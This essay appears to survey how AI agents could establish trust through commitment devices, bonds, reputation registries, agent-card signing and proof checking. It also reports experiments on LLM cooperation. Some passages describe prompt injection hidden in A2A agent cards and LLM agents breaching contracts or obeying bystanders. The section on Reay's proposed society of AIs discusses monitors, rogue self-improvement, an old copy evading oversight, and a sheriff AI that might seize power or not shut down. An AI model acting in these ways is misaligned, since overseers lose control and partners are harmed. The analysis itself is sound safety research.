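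They also prove that these methods work in many games besides the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a game has an equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, a mediator, a payment contract or sufficiently likely repetition can each create an equilibrium with the better outcome's payoffs. In the dilemmas they study, however, universal defection remains an equilibrium.

### Binding a later self

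A commitment device binds an agent to a future action in a way that others can check. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* uses the example of chicken, a game in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other can see that they must swerve to avoid a crash.

Conditional commitments are more useful for cooperation than unconditional ones. In 2010, Adam Kalai and colleagues studied two players who each choose a commitment device that responds to the other player's device, not to the other player's move. This avoids the circularity of two promises that each depend on the other. They proved that one set of simple devices can support every achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. The players can also decline to commit and play the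 original game.

To get a deal, an AI may need to bind itself to act against its own later interest. In a scenario from an online discussion, an established group of AIs asks a newcomer to submit to its rules in return for resources. Once the newcomer has submitted, the group gains nothing by handing them over, and a newcomer that foresees this will refuse. Suppose the newcomer gets 3 by staying outside, and nothing if it submits and the group breaks its promise. A promise of 4 persuades it only if it thinks the chance that the group will keep its promise is above 3/4, while for a promise of 6 the chance need only be above 1/2. The group therefore does not need to prove that it will keep its promise, but with better evidence it can offer less.

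Later deals can reduce the value of a promise even if nobody breaks it. The group might promise resources to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and then bargain with another that wants as few as possible. To allow for later deals, the group could offer each partner a share instead of a fixed amount. If it expects five deals and can spare 5*X* in total, it could promise each partner 5*X*/*N*, where *N* is the final number of deals. Each partner would get *X* if the forecast is right, but only *X*/2 if there are ten deals. However, someone could create fake newcomers to increase *N*.

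Some devices remove the option to cheat. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) uses an arrangement like Tegmark and Omohundro's, in which an agent can act only after proving that the action follows the rules. In one example, the agent arranges a trip under a contract that limits spending to 2,000, allows disclosures only to the consulate and requires hotels with a rating of at least 7. The agent must submit each action with a proof that it meets these terms. If the proof is wrong, a checker called the Airlock blocks the action and returns the reason, so the agent can correct it. Even a dishonest agent therefore cannot overspend through the tools that the Airlock checks. The Airlock cannot guarantee that the agent gets the visa needed for the trip, because that decision belongs to the consulate.

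A machine might also bind itself by forgetting. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that an agent cannot sustain threats based on past offers once it has credibly erased them, which may make bargaining more efficient. A hidden copy of the offers would let the agent keep making such threats, so the proposal depends on secure hardware.

Better commitment devices can also make conflict worse. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If each AI locks in its demand before it can verify what the other has done, the demands total 120% and neither successor can back down. The agenda therefore favours commitments that change how agents bargain and leave all of them better off, however they would otherwise have bargained.

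### How language models respond

Tewolde and colleagues compared these mechanisms using six language models released in 2024 and 2025. The models played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and were told to maximise their own points. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design and the players voted on which to use. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates fully. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

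| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Payment contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Seeing a new partner's past conduct helped much less, with an average score of 0.32 at best. The differences are surprising because mediators, contracts and repetition can all, in theory, support full cooperation with simple strategies. A designer therefore has to test whether real agents can use a mechanism, as well as prove that it works for perfectly rational ones.

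Payment contracts in this experiment took effect automatically. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) studied contracts that the agents had to carry out themselves. A customer and a supplier negotiated a catering contract and then performed it over several simulated weeks, with uncertain prices, spoiled food and lost deliveries. Language models breached their contracts with cooperative partners in 16–90% of runs, depending on the model and setting, and making the contracts easier to keep did not solve the problem. Direct instructions or institutional incentives reduced the rate to 2.8–13.1%, but the agents earned significantly less.

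The agents also often negotiated poorly. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine model pairings agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. The agents rarely added clauses for events such as a failed delivery unless prompted to, although such clauses could have improved the contracts.

Incentives also cannot make an agent do what it is unable to do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) defines a commitment by who owes the action, to whom, what the action is, what triggers it, when it is due and what would release the debtor. An agent with no way to act after the conversation ends may still promise to send a reminder tomorrow. A bond would penalize the agent after it failed to send the reminder, but checking beforehand whether it has the tools to send one would be more useful.

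Agents also make mistakes about who can cancel a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested agents in a simulated workplace. Smaller models kept a promise even after the person they had made it to released them from it. Larger models, and models that reasoned first, dropped a promise when anyone told them to. Nearly all models obeyed a bystander who reinstated a cancelled promise. Giving the agent a record of its promises and a rule about who may release it from them corrected much of this behaviour.

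### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

Scaling Trust, a programme from the British research funder ARIA, may be the largest attempt to build such mechanisms into usable tools. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes it as a £49.8 million programme. It aims partly to make contracts cheap enough for very small matters. For example, a delivery vehicle's agent could automatically pay residents' agents for two pence of pollution before entering their street, an amount too small for anyone to draft a contract over today.

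ARIA's programme rests on the claim that researchers can make progress on agents' coordination with others separately from their intelligence and their alignment with the user, "even with ‘stupid’ and ‘misaligned’ agents". The formula for bonds partly supports this, since *q* and *B* do not depend on whether an agent is kind or honest. But a bond works only if the agent understands the incentive and values what it would lose. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating to the mediator was its best choice and still picked a random move to stay unpredictable. It scored 0.24 under mediation, while three other models scored above 0.85. Coordination therefore depends more on intelligence than ARIA's claim suggests.

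ARIA divides a coordinating agent's work into four components. A patient might want a researcher to confirm one fact about their health record without seeing the rest.

1. Requirement gathering turns the patient's vague wishes into a security policy, which states what the agent may reveal and to whom.
2. Negotiation combines the patient's policy with the researcher's into one that both accept.
3. A security reasoner turns the shared policy into a protocol, such as a zero-knowledge proof of the one fact.
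4. A report turns the record of what happened into a short statement that the patient can check.

ARIA expects to spend most of its effort on the second and third components, negotiation and security reasoning. Before the main programme, it paid for short exploratory projects, which it dates from December 2025 to February 2026. In one of them, Samuele Marro, Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa had language-model agents that did not trust each other negotiate agreements and write them as smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. In ARIA's interview *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro reports that the agents produced useful contracts and could enforce them, and he proposes trying groups of up to 1,000 agents next. This shows that the whole process is possible, but the interview gives no success rates, so it is little help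 to a company deciding whether to rely on the process.

Kiran Gopinathan of the Basis Research Institute ran another of the projects, on formally verified coordination. In *Pact*, Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026) argue that agreements in ordinary language are ambiguous and unenforceable, and that agents can manipulate each other while negotiating them. They therefore designed a programming language for writing agreements, also called Pact. A programmer describes the whole interaction once, and the software derives each agent's part. It matches every message to a recipient so that the agents never get stuck waiting for each other.

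Earlier languages could also do this, but they did not represent why an agent would follow the protocol. Pact adds each agent's choices, the things it values and facts outside anyone's control, which turns the protocol into a formal game. In a test, a seller knew a book's quality and chose its price, while the buyer saw only the price. A naive buyer took a high price as a sign of quality, so the seller charged a high price for any book. When the buyer reasoned further about the seller, it gave the price less weight. An agent could use this kind of analysis to decide whether to accept a protocol. The language is still preliminary, and its designers have not yet proved that the translation into games is correct.

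The programme's main test will be the Arena, a physical site in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy. ARIA plans for the agents to trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products, while other teams earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. The scores will measure both how well agents complete their tasks and how well they keep to their security policies. The initial prize pool is £8 million. ARIA had planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to launch it in early 2027. Until then, evidence that the programme's approach works against determined attackers will be limited.

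### Trustworthiness or a substitute for it

On one view, a bond large enough to make cooperation the better choice makes an agent trustworthy, because even a self-interested agent will then do what its partner relies on it to do. Repeated dealing also fits Russell Hardin's account, in which people are trustworthy because they value continuing a relationship. Over time, enforcement may also change which agents exist. In Tewolde and colleagues' simulations, selection favoured defection when there was no mechanism and cooperation when there was one.

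The opposite answer is that the bond replaces trustworthiness. The same language models that cooperated under contracts almost always defected without them, and they gave mostly self-interested reasons for their choices. An owner can post a bond without changing anything in the agent, and the good behaviour may end when the bond does. On Annette Baier's account, a partner who relies on the bond is not trusting the agent.

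The first answer is enough for a buyer whose deal the bond fully covers. The second better predicts how the agent will behave in deals the bond does not cover. A buyer should therefore not treat a thousand honest deals under a bond as evidence that the seller would be honest without one.

### Harms and breaches that a bond does not cover

A bond large enough to deter cheating may not cover the harm, because deterrence depends on what the cheater gains and compensation depends on what the victim loses. Suppose an agent can post at most $10,000 and an arbiter catches half of all breaches. The expected penalty is then $5,000, so the bond deters only breaches that would gain the agent less than that. If the agent leaks medical records by mistake and causes $10 million of harm, the bond has not prevented the leak and covers at most a thousandth of the damage. When the possible harm is this large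 or irreversible, preventing the agent from taking the dangerous action is safer.

A bond doesn't work if breaches can't be detected. Even a party that knows about a breach may struggle to prove it in court. AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract?* expresses doubt that data logs, model weights or an agent's explanations would meet legal standards of proof. It also notes that every US state bars non-lawyers from drafting legal documents for others, which may prevent agents from writing some contracts.

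The two banks could partly avoid this problem by paying for results. Bank A can't see whether Bank B has kept back its best patterns, but it can count the frauds that Bank B's patterns help it catch. If it pays Bank B for each fraud caught, Bank B has a reason to send better patterns. Bank B will still keep a pattern to itself if being the only one to use it is worth more than the payments, so Bank A has to set the price high enough.

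### Disputes over meaning

An outside authority can enforce an agreement only if it knows what the agents agreed to. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats a contract as a solution because it gives everyone the same record. The paper tests forms ranging from natural language to code. Code leaves less room for interpretation, but it can enforce only what it can check. A smart contract could confirm that a file has the agreed hash before releasing the payment, but it couldn't confirm that the records in the file are genuine.

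A Ricardian contract, which Ian Grigg introduced in 1996, ties legal prose to machine-readable terms. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian* reports the two companies' announcement that AI agents, each with its own incorporated company, had negotiated, signed and carried out such a contract. The prose gives a court something to read if the program does the wrong thing. But if the prose promises genuine records and the code pays for any file with the right hash, a seller of invented records can get paid despite breaching the prose, and someone still has to decide which one counts.

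### Who runs the enforcement

Every mechanism except repeated dealing depends on a third party or a machine that can fail. *draft-laxsharma-pact-00*, an early version of a proposed internet standard unrelated to Basis's language, would let agents settle deals without a marketplace between them. Both sides would post bonds, and the deal would go through unless someone proved fraud. But the revised version, *PACT* (2026), leaves identity, payment networks and the forum for disputes to other systems, which the agents would need to trust before the bonds could protect them.

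A mediator may also have reasons to cheat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player would pay up to 1 for the mediator to defect secretly on its behalf, because its payoff would rise from 2 to 3. A mediator that handled 1,000 deals at once could sell 1,000 betrayals, so its own bond would have to outweigh all of them together. Someone would then have to hold that bond, which raises the same problem again. The problem is less serious than it looks, because thousands of agents can share the cost of inspecting one mediator, whereas they could not afford to inspect every partner.

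Blockchains spread enforcement across many computers, so no single operator can keep the money. But the operators who order the transactions can profit from seeing them first. If an agent commits to paying up to $10 for something on sale at $6, an operator could buy it first and resell it to the agent for $10. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* uses this kind of attack to argue that methods for cooperation need testing against real financial incentives.

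People have undermined enforcement by smart contract, although Marro describes it as something that nobody can undermine. In 2016, attackers used a bug in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, to take about $50 million in cryptocurrency. Although the program had followed its code, most of Ethereum's users then overrode the contract by adopting a changed version of the ledger that returned the money to investors.

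## How a community of trusting machines could start and grow

Every way of verifying a partner relies on something the agent already trusts. A proof needs a program to check it, attestation needs the chip maker's keys, and a shared inspector needs hardware that both sides accept. An agent could check its proof checker with a second program, but then it would have to trust the second program. This is the central difficulty of bootstrapping, which means starting cooperation among agents that have no prior reason to trust one another. The checking has to stop somewhere, so the agents need a starting point they all have some reason to accept.

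### Three starting points

Trust between agents could start from a common owner, from an outside authority, or from small exchanges whose stakes rise as the agents build a record. Which starting point they choose depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish single governance, where one organisation runs every agent, from federated governance, where several organisations accept common rules, and from open environments, where agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs.

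A community of agents is easiest to start when they all have the same owner, because the owner knows which programs it installed and can correct them. But a flaw in a shared design affects every copy, and Yao, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agent Network* that a network of trustworthy agents is not automatically trustworthy. For example, an agent that reads messages might pass on a request to wire $480,000 to a supplier's new account, and the agent that makes payments might obey because the request came from another agent in the network.

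An outside authority can introduce agents whose owners have never met. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. The merchant and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase. The merchant doesn't need to know anything about the agent, because it already trusts the card network to pay. But an authority vouches only for what it has checked, which here is that the agent has permission to pay, not that it negotiates honestly.

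Open environments have no such authority. Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. They compare the situation with website security before Let's Encrypt, which made encrypted connections nearly universal by issuing free certificates automatically. They think nobody has both the standing and the funding to do the same for agents. They advise owners to assume that any unknown partner may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first.

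That leaves small exchanges. Suppose an agent gains *G* if its partner honours the first deal and loses *L* if it cheats, and that after each success the agent multiplies the size of the deal by *g*. If the partner cheats after *n* honest deals, the agent's total is

*G*(*g*ⁿ − 1)/(*g* − 1) − *Lg*ⁿ.

When *g* = 1 + *G*/*L*, this equals −*L* for every *n*. An agent that raises its stakes at this rate therefore never ends up worse off than if the partner had cheated in the first deal. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, the agent can triple the stakes each time. After three honest deals it has gained 2 + 6 + 18 = 26. If the partner cheats in the fourth, the agent loses 27, for a net loss of 1. After seven honest deals, the stakes are more than a thousand times larger. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 98, however, the stakes can grow by only about 2% per deal, and a thousandfold increase takes 342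 deals.

The rule limits what an agent can lose to one partner. It doesn't stop a cheat from building up a good record with many agents and then cheating them all at once, or from coming back under another name. It is also slow, since each agent has to build trust with each partner from scratch. Agents could save time by sharing their records.

### False identities and fresh starts

A reputation system collects reports on past deals and shows them to possible partners. A machine's owner can defeat it by creating many identities that praise one another, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. John Douceur analysed the attack in 2002 for networks without a central authority. Members of such a network can test whether two identities belong to different machines by giving both a hard puzzle at the same time. But a machine with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest member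 can solve 1,000 puzzles at once and pass as 1,000 members. If the tests are not simultaneous, it can take them one after another and pass as any number of members.

Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't solve this, because a cheat with enough accepted identities can use them to vouch for more. Douceur concluded that, except under unrealistic conditions, only a central authority can prevent the attack. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or around 88 agents per owner. Running many agents is not fraud, but a reputation system that counted each one as an independent witness would greatly overestimate how many independent opinions it had.

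Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that easily obtained new names cause trouble even if nobody uses two at once. Suppose agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly with changing partners, everyone can see the record attached to each name, and δ is again the weight an agent gives to the next round. An agent in good standing gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If it can then take a new name and be treated as well as before, it gains 1 every time it defects, and nothing deters it from doing so.

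Newcomers therefore have to start at a disadvantage. If a new name is worth *D* less than an established one, defecting gains 1 now and costs *D* in the next round, so it doesn't pay as long as

δ*D* ≥ 1.

With δ = 0.8, *D* must be at least 1.25. Established members could impose this loss by defecting once against each newcomer, which must cooperate anyway to earn its standing. The newcomer then gets −1 instead of 2, so it loses 3, which is more than necessary. An entry fee of 1.25 would be enough and waste less, because the community could spend the money.

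Honest newcomers bear this cost. If 50 honest agents join a community of 1,000 in each round to replace others that leave, they pay 62.5 units a round to deter cheats who never appear if the fee works. Friedman and Resnick proved that no arrangement in their model achieves much more cooperation than making newcomers pay their dues. The fee also has to rise with the amount an agent could gain by cheating. If an agent could gain $50,000 by cheating on one order, the fee at the same δ would have to be $62,500, which would keep out most honest newcomers too. A returnable deposit is easier to bear, but it is a bond rather than a fee.

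Friedman and Resnick also suggested that an authority give each participant one name for life within a community. With suitable cryptography, the authority wouldn't have to know which name belonged to whom. Limiting each participant to one name would prevent both fresh starts and Sybil attacks. For agents, the name would have to belong to the owner, since anyone can copy a program. But this scheme again requires a trusted issuer, which open environments lack.

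Reid and colleagues say that systems that use language models to summarise what agents report about each other give too much weight to praise and too little to criticism. They found no working reputation system that deals with both this bias and Sybil attacks.

### What current standards record

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets AI agents find other agents and give them tasks. Google launched it in April 2025. The first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August, according to *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). More than 150 organisations back the standard, but *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it.

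Under A2A, each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address to receive its work, or hide instructions in the description for the reading agent's language model to follow. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes a defence in which the publisher puts the card into a standard form, so that spacing and field order can't affect the signature, and then signs it. The reading agent puts the card into the same form and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the card.

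A dishonest agent can sign its card as correctly as an honest one. The foundation presents signed cards as a way to verify identity, but Ghumare more carefully notes that the signature protects the card's contents, and the reader must still decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the key. A2A has no standard registry for looking up that organisation. The card also provides no evidence that the agent does what it advertises.

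De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) objected in *ERC-8004* that A2A assumed trust between agents, so they proposed three public registries on the Ethereum blockchain. The first gives each agent an identity that points to a description of its services. The second collects ratings from customers. The third records the results of independent checks, such as attestation or a cryptographic proof that the agent ran the right model.

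The standard went live in January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May. They found more than 173,000 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service. The third registry, which is the most useful for verification, was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

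The ratings were nearly worthless. On each chain, at least 98.7% came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. The registry calculates a plain average and accepts almost any number as a rating, so a single rating can produce any score. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would help little, because most agents had so few ratings that one perfect score was enough to lift them above 90. On Base, submitting a rating cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent there had received 70 cents in payments.

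Xiong and colleagues also traced which account first funded each reviewer's account, and flagged groups of accounts that shared a source. The flagged groups contained 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Without the flagged reviewers' ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have had no ratings left. A shared source doesn't prove fraud, since a company might fund accounts for many real customers. But in the largest groups, the accounts moved from agent to agent giving the same scores and labels, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion.

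A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, required an agent to give a customer signed permission before the customer could rate it, and limited scores to a range of 0 to 100. The version now running has neither restriction. Requiring permission would have stopped strangers from ruining an agent's score, but the agent could still have given permission to its own fake customers and refused it to unhappy real ones. The draft warned that Sybil attacks would still be possible.

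Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting only ratings tied to a real payment, replacing the average with the median, and limiting the influence of each owner instead of each account. The limit per owner matters most, because an agent can easily pay itself through a second account and lose only the transaction fee. But such a limit requires knowing who the owners are, which is the information Reid and colleagues identified as missing.

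A record can also pass to a program that did not earn it. In ERC-8004, each agent is a token that its owner can sell, and the ratings stay with the token. A buyer could therefore run a different program under an honest agent's record. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, address, software version, spending authority, permitted tasks and past conduct. A partner would then at least notice when one of them changed.

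### Reay's society of AIs

Registries record conduct but don't stop anyone from misbehaving. Reay (2018), in *Trustworthy Computing*, proposed a community that would. His aim was a group of AIs, which he calls a posse, whose members agree not to improve themselves as fast as they can and act together against any AI that does. He gives the work to four kinds of program:

- The gateway controls a shared network of computers and decides which programs may run there. It follows mechanical rules agreed by the members, so it doesn't need to be intelligent.
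- The watcher looks for signs of AIs running on computers outside the shared network.
- Each monitor can read the inner workings of one member and checks that it keeps to the agreed standards.
- The sheriff investigates when the watcher or a monitor raises an alarm, proposes a response, and carries it out if the members approve.

Suppose the community has 20 members of similar ability. A new member joins in these steps:

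1. The members prepare a monitor for it, with a fixed amount of computing to use over a fixed number of days. Everyone can read the monitor's code, including the newcomer.
2. When all are satisfied, the newcomer and every member send the gateway signed messages that approve this exact program, identified by its hash.
3. The gateway starts the monitor, which creates its own pair of keys and tells the newcomer that it is ready.
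4. The newcomer writes a transparent version of itself that meets the group's standards, and gives the monitor access to read it.
5. If the monitor finds that this version complies, it tells the gateway, which starts the version on the shared network.
6. The new copy tells the old one that the move has succeeded.

Shortly before the monitor's time runs out, the members replace it with a more capable one. This gives the newcomer an unbroken record showing that it complied when it joined and has since made no change that its monitor couldn't understand. A short-lived monitor also has less time to do harm if it is faulty. But the record is reliable only if every handover is sound. If the members replace the monitor every month and each handover has a 0.1% chance of letting in a faulty one unnoticed, the chance of at least one such failure in ten years is about 11%.

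The admission procedure handles the choice of inspector well, because both sides approve the same code before it runs. The inspection is less convincing, because a monitor that could understand the inner workings of an advanced AI would probably be a learned model, and nobody could establish its honesty by reading its code. The last step also leaves the newcomer's old copy running outside the shared network. Nothing in the procedure shows that this copy shuts down, so members would have to rely on the watcher to find it.

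Reay treats the watcher as a member with its own monitor, because its task never ends. The members would keep it capable, without letting it improve itself, by giving it pieces of their own code that were a few months old. They could run several watchers built from different combinations of these pieces, so that a flaw in one member's code wouldn't keep every watcher from noticing a problem.

### An enforcer too capable to check

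If twenty equal members each lend the sheriff 90% of their computing power, the sheriff has 18 times one member's full computing power. That is enough against a rogue whose methods are about as efficient as theirs. If the rogue finds a way to use its computers a thousand times more efficiently, the sheriff's computing power is not enough, as Reay acknowledges, unless the gateway controls something the rogue needs.

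The sheriff must therefore be free to improve itself faster than the rogue does. By the time the sheriff is ahead, its code may be too complex for the members or any monitor to check. Reay admits that such a sheriff might persuade humanity to give it the whole shared network, and might then destroy the other AIs along with the rogue. He says the hardest problem in the scheme is creating a sheriff that willingly shuts itself down afterwards, but he offers two reasons to think this is easier than building an AI that could safely be in charge permanently.

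His first reason is that the task is short. A sheriff has to decide only how to stop one rogue, whereas an AI that governs for thousands of years has to decide what a much-changed humanity would want, and small misunderstandings of its purpose can grow. If the sheriff found that blowing up the Earth was the surest way to stop the rogue, it could easily work out that the members wouldn't want that.

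This reply addresses the danger that the sheriff misunderstands its orders, but the members mainly worry that it will understand them and do something else. Elapsed time is also a poor measure of how far its goals could drift. If drift comes from rewriting, a sheriff that rewrites itself a thousand times in a week may drift further than an ordinary member does in years.

Reay's second reason is that the sheriff only has to be good enough to overtake the rogue and finish the job, not to run the world. Meanwhile, the slower society gives people more time to work out a long-term design. This is the better argument, because a limited goal gives the sheriff less reason to gather power. But the members can't fix a safe limit in advance, because the sheriff has to overtake the rogue however capable it becomes. The limit also helps only if the sheriff stops when it has finished, and the members can't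 check that it will.

Both replies support the claim that a sheriff is easier to build than a permanent ruler, but neither shows that the members could trust the sheriff. The members would be safer giving extra computers to many copies of a program they had already checked, without letting it rewrite itself. This would work against a rogue with ordinary methods, but not against one with a thousandfold advantage. Such a community therefore depends on noticing rogues early and on no member getting far ahead of the rest.

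### Trusting a member that has changed

A member that rewrites itself is a new program, and evidence about the old one may no longer apply. If a short, proven program controls the member's payments, the proof still holds after any change to the model behind that program. Tests, however, must be repeated after each update that might affect the behaviour a partner relies on. By the rule of three, the partner needs about 300 tests without a failure each time to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

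Ideally, an agent would prove that its successor will be safe before making a change. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found an obstacle to this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They consider an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. Suppose the agent uses Peano arithmetic (PA) for its proofs and wants to hand over to a cleverer successor that follows the same rule.

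1. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that if the successor takes an action *b*, then PA proves "*b* is safe".
2. To conclude that *b* is in fact safe, the agent also needs "if PA proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe".
3. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this second statement only if it already proves that *b* is safe.

The agent could therefore approve the successor only by first proving that every action the successor might take is safe. It would then have no use for the successor's greater ability. In this case, the theorem that lets two DupocBots cooperate prevents an agent from trusting an equal.

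An agent with stronger axioms can approve a successor with weaker ones. For example, an agent that uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, can trust a successor that uses PA, at least for safety claims that a single counterexample would refute. But each generation loses an axiom. An agent that starts with 100 such axioms, each stating that the system below it is consistent, can approve a line of 100 successors, the last of which can't approve another.

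Researchers have found ways around parts of the problem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe an endless sequence of systems in which each can trust the next, but it relies on a technical trick that gives little insight into why a successor deserves trust. In another 2013 paper, Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced proof with probability and showed that a system can hold beliefs about its own probabilities that are accurate to within any margin, however small. They gave no practical way to compute those probabilities. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own later judgements. It is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't cover any particular decision.

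The obstacle arises only when an agent has to approve in advance everything its successor will ever prove. A community can avoid it by checking actions instead of successors, as the Airlock does in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. The community then needs to trust only the checker, and members can rewrite themselves as they like. Checking actions works only for rules that someone can state formally, and it makes the checker the one part that members cannot casually replace.

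### Corrupted checking tools

The checker is itself a program that someone built with other programs. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how much this matters in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates human-readable source code into the machine code a computer runs. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. When it compiled the program that checks users' passwords, it inserted a secret way in. When it compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both additions again.

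The attacker could then delete the additions from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the source of the compiler or the password program would find nothing wrong, and recompiling everything would reproduce the attack. A proof checker could be corrupted in the same way. Two agents might read every line of its source, agree that it was correct, and still run a version that accepted false proofs from whoever had tampered with the compiler.

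David A. Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling, in work published in 2005 and 2009. To use it, an agent needs a compiler's source code, a suspect machine-code version that the compiler supposedly produced by compiling its own source, and a second, unrelated compiler.

1. It compiles the source with the second compiler. The result should behave like an honest version of the suspect compiler, although its machine code will look different, because a different compiler produced it.
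2. It uses this result to compile the same source again.
3. It compares the new result with the suspect version, bit by bit.

If the compiler always produces the same output from the same input, and the source is the true source of the suspect version, the two must be identical. A hidden addition would appear as a difference. The test can miss the attack only if the second compiler, or something else used in the test, contains a matching attack. The second compiler can have other faults, or even be malicious in other ways, without hiding the attack.

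The test suits agents that are strangers to each other, because each can run it with a compiler of its own choice. Neither has to trust the other's compiler, and if both tests succeed, both have grounds to accept the same machine code for the compiler being tested. They can then use that compiler to build a proof checker whose source is short enough for each to examine. Both agents still depend on hardware, but each can use its own.

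The method shows only that machine code matches its source, so it wouldn't catch a fault visible in the source itself. It also doesn't extend easily to a learned model used as an inspector. To show that a model's weights came from the stated data and training program, an agent would have to repeat the training exactly, using roughly as much computation as the original run, and even a perfect match wouldn't show what the model had learned from the data. Strangers can therefore agree on a compiler and a proof checker much more easily than on a model to judge their conduct.

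## How present AI agents trust one another, and when their cooperation harms others

Most language-model agents in use today cannot inspect each other's programs, so they judge a partner by its past behavior and its messages. Experiments can test whether agents rely on trustworthy partners and whether they stop relying on a partner that proves untrustworthy.

### A game in which checking costs a coin

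*Trust Between AI Agents*, from June 2026, measures trust by how much an agent spends on checking its teammates. Four agents, A to D, need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each has one arithmetic puzzle and knows only that puzzle's answer. For the other three it sees which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. In each round an agent can do one of three things:

- pass;
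- pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it;
- volunteer a password.

A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Agents that escape score the coins they have left, and the others score zero.

A, B and C ran on the model under test. D followed a script that determined when its answers were wrong. Some models check more than others regardless of what their partners do, so the study compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

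| Model | No memory | D always right | Change | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

With a reliable D, the four more capable models made roughly 60–85% fewer checks, while Gemini Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini made 41% fewer, but it had made few to begin with. The study is inconsistent about whether this drop was statistically significant.

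A simple calculation suggests that the four models were right to stop checking. Suppose an agent with four coins is about to volunteer and doubts one answer, which is wrong with probability *e*. Volunteering at once is worth 4(1 − *e*) coins on average, while checking first leaves it with 3 coins. Checking is therefore better only if *e* is greater than 1/4, and after several games without an error, *e* is probably much lower than that. The calculation leaves out the danger of spending another round in the room, which is a further reason not to check.

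### After a mistake

When D was wrong in the first game and right in the next ten, most of the models checked more than when D was always right. Gemini Pro checked about as much as its version without memory, but Sonnet's average was almost the same as when D was always right. Established trust could also decline. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus's checks per game rose from 1.33 to 2.51, and Sonnet's from 2.20 to 2.87.

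The models also differed in whom they checked. After D's error in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% for its version without memory. For Gemini Pro, the figures were 28% with memory and 3% without. Opus and Sonnet still aimed only about a quarter of their checks at D, so they also renewed their suspicion of D's teammates, which had made no mistake.

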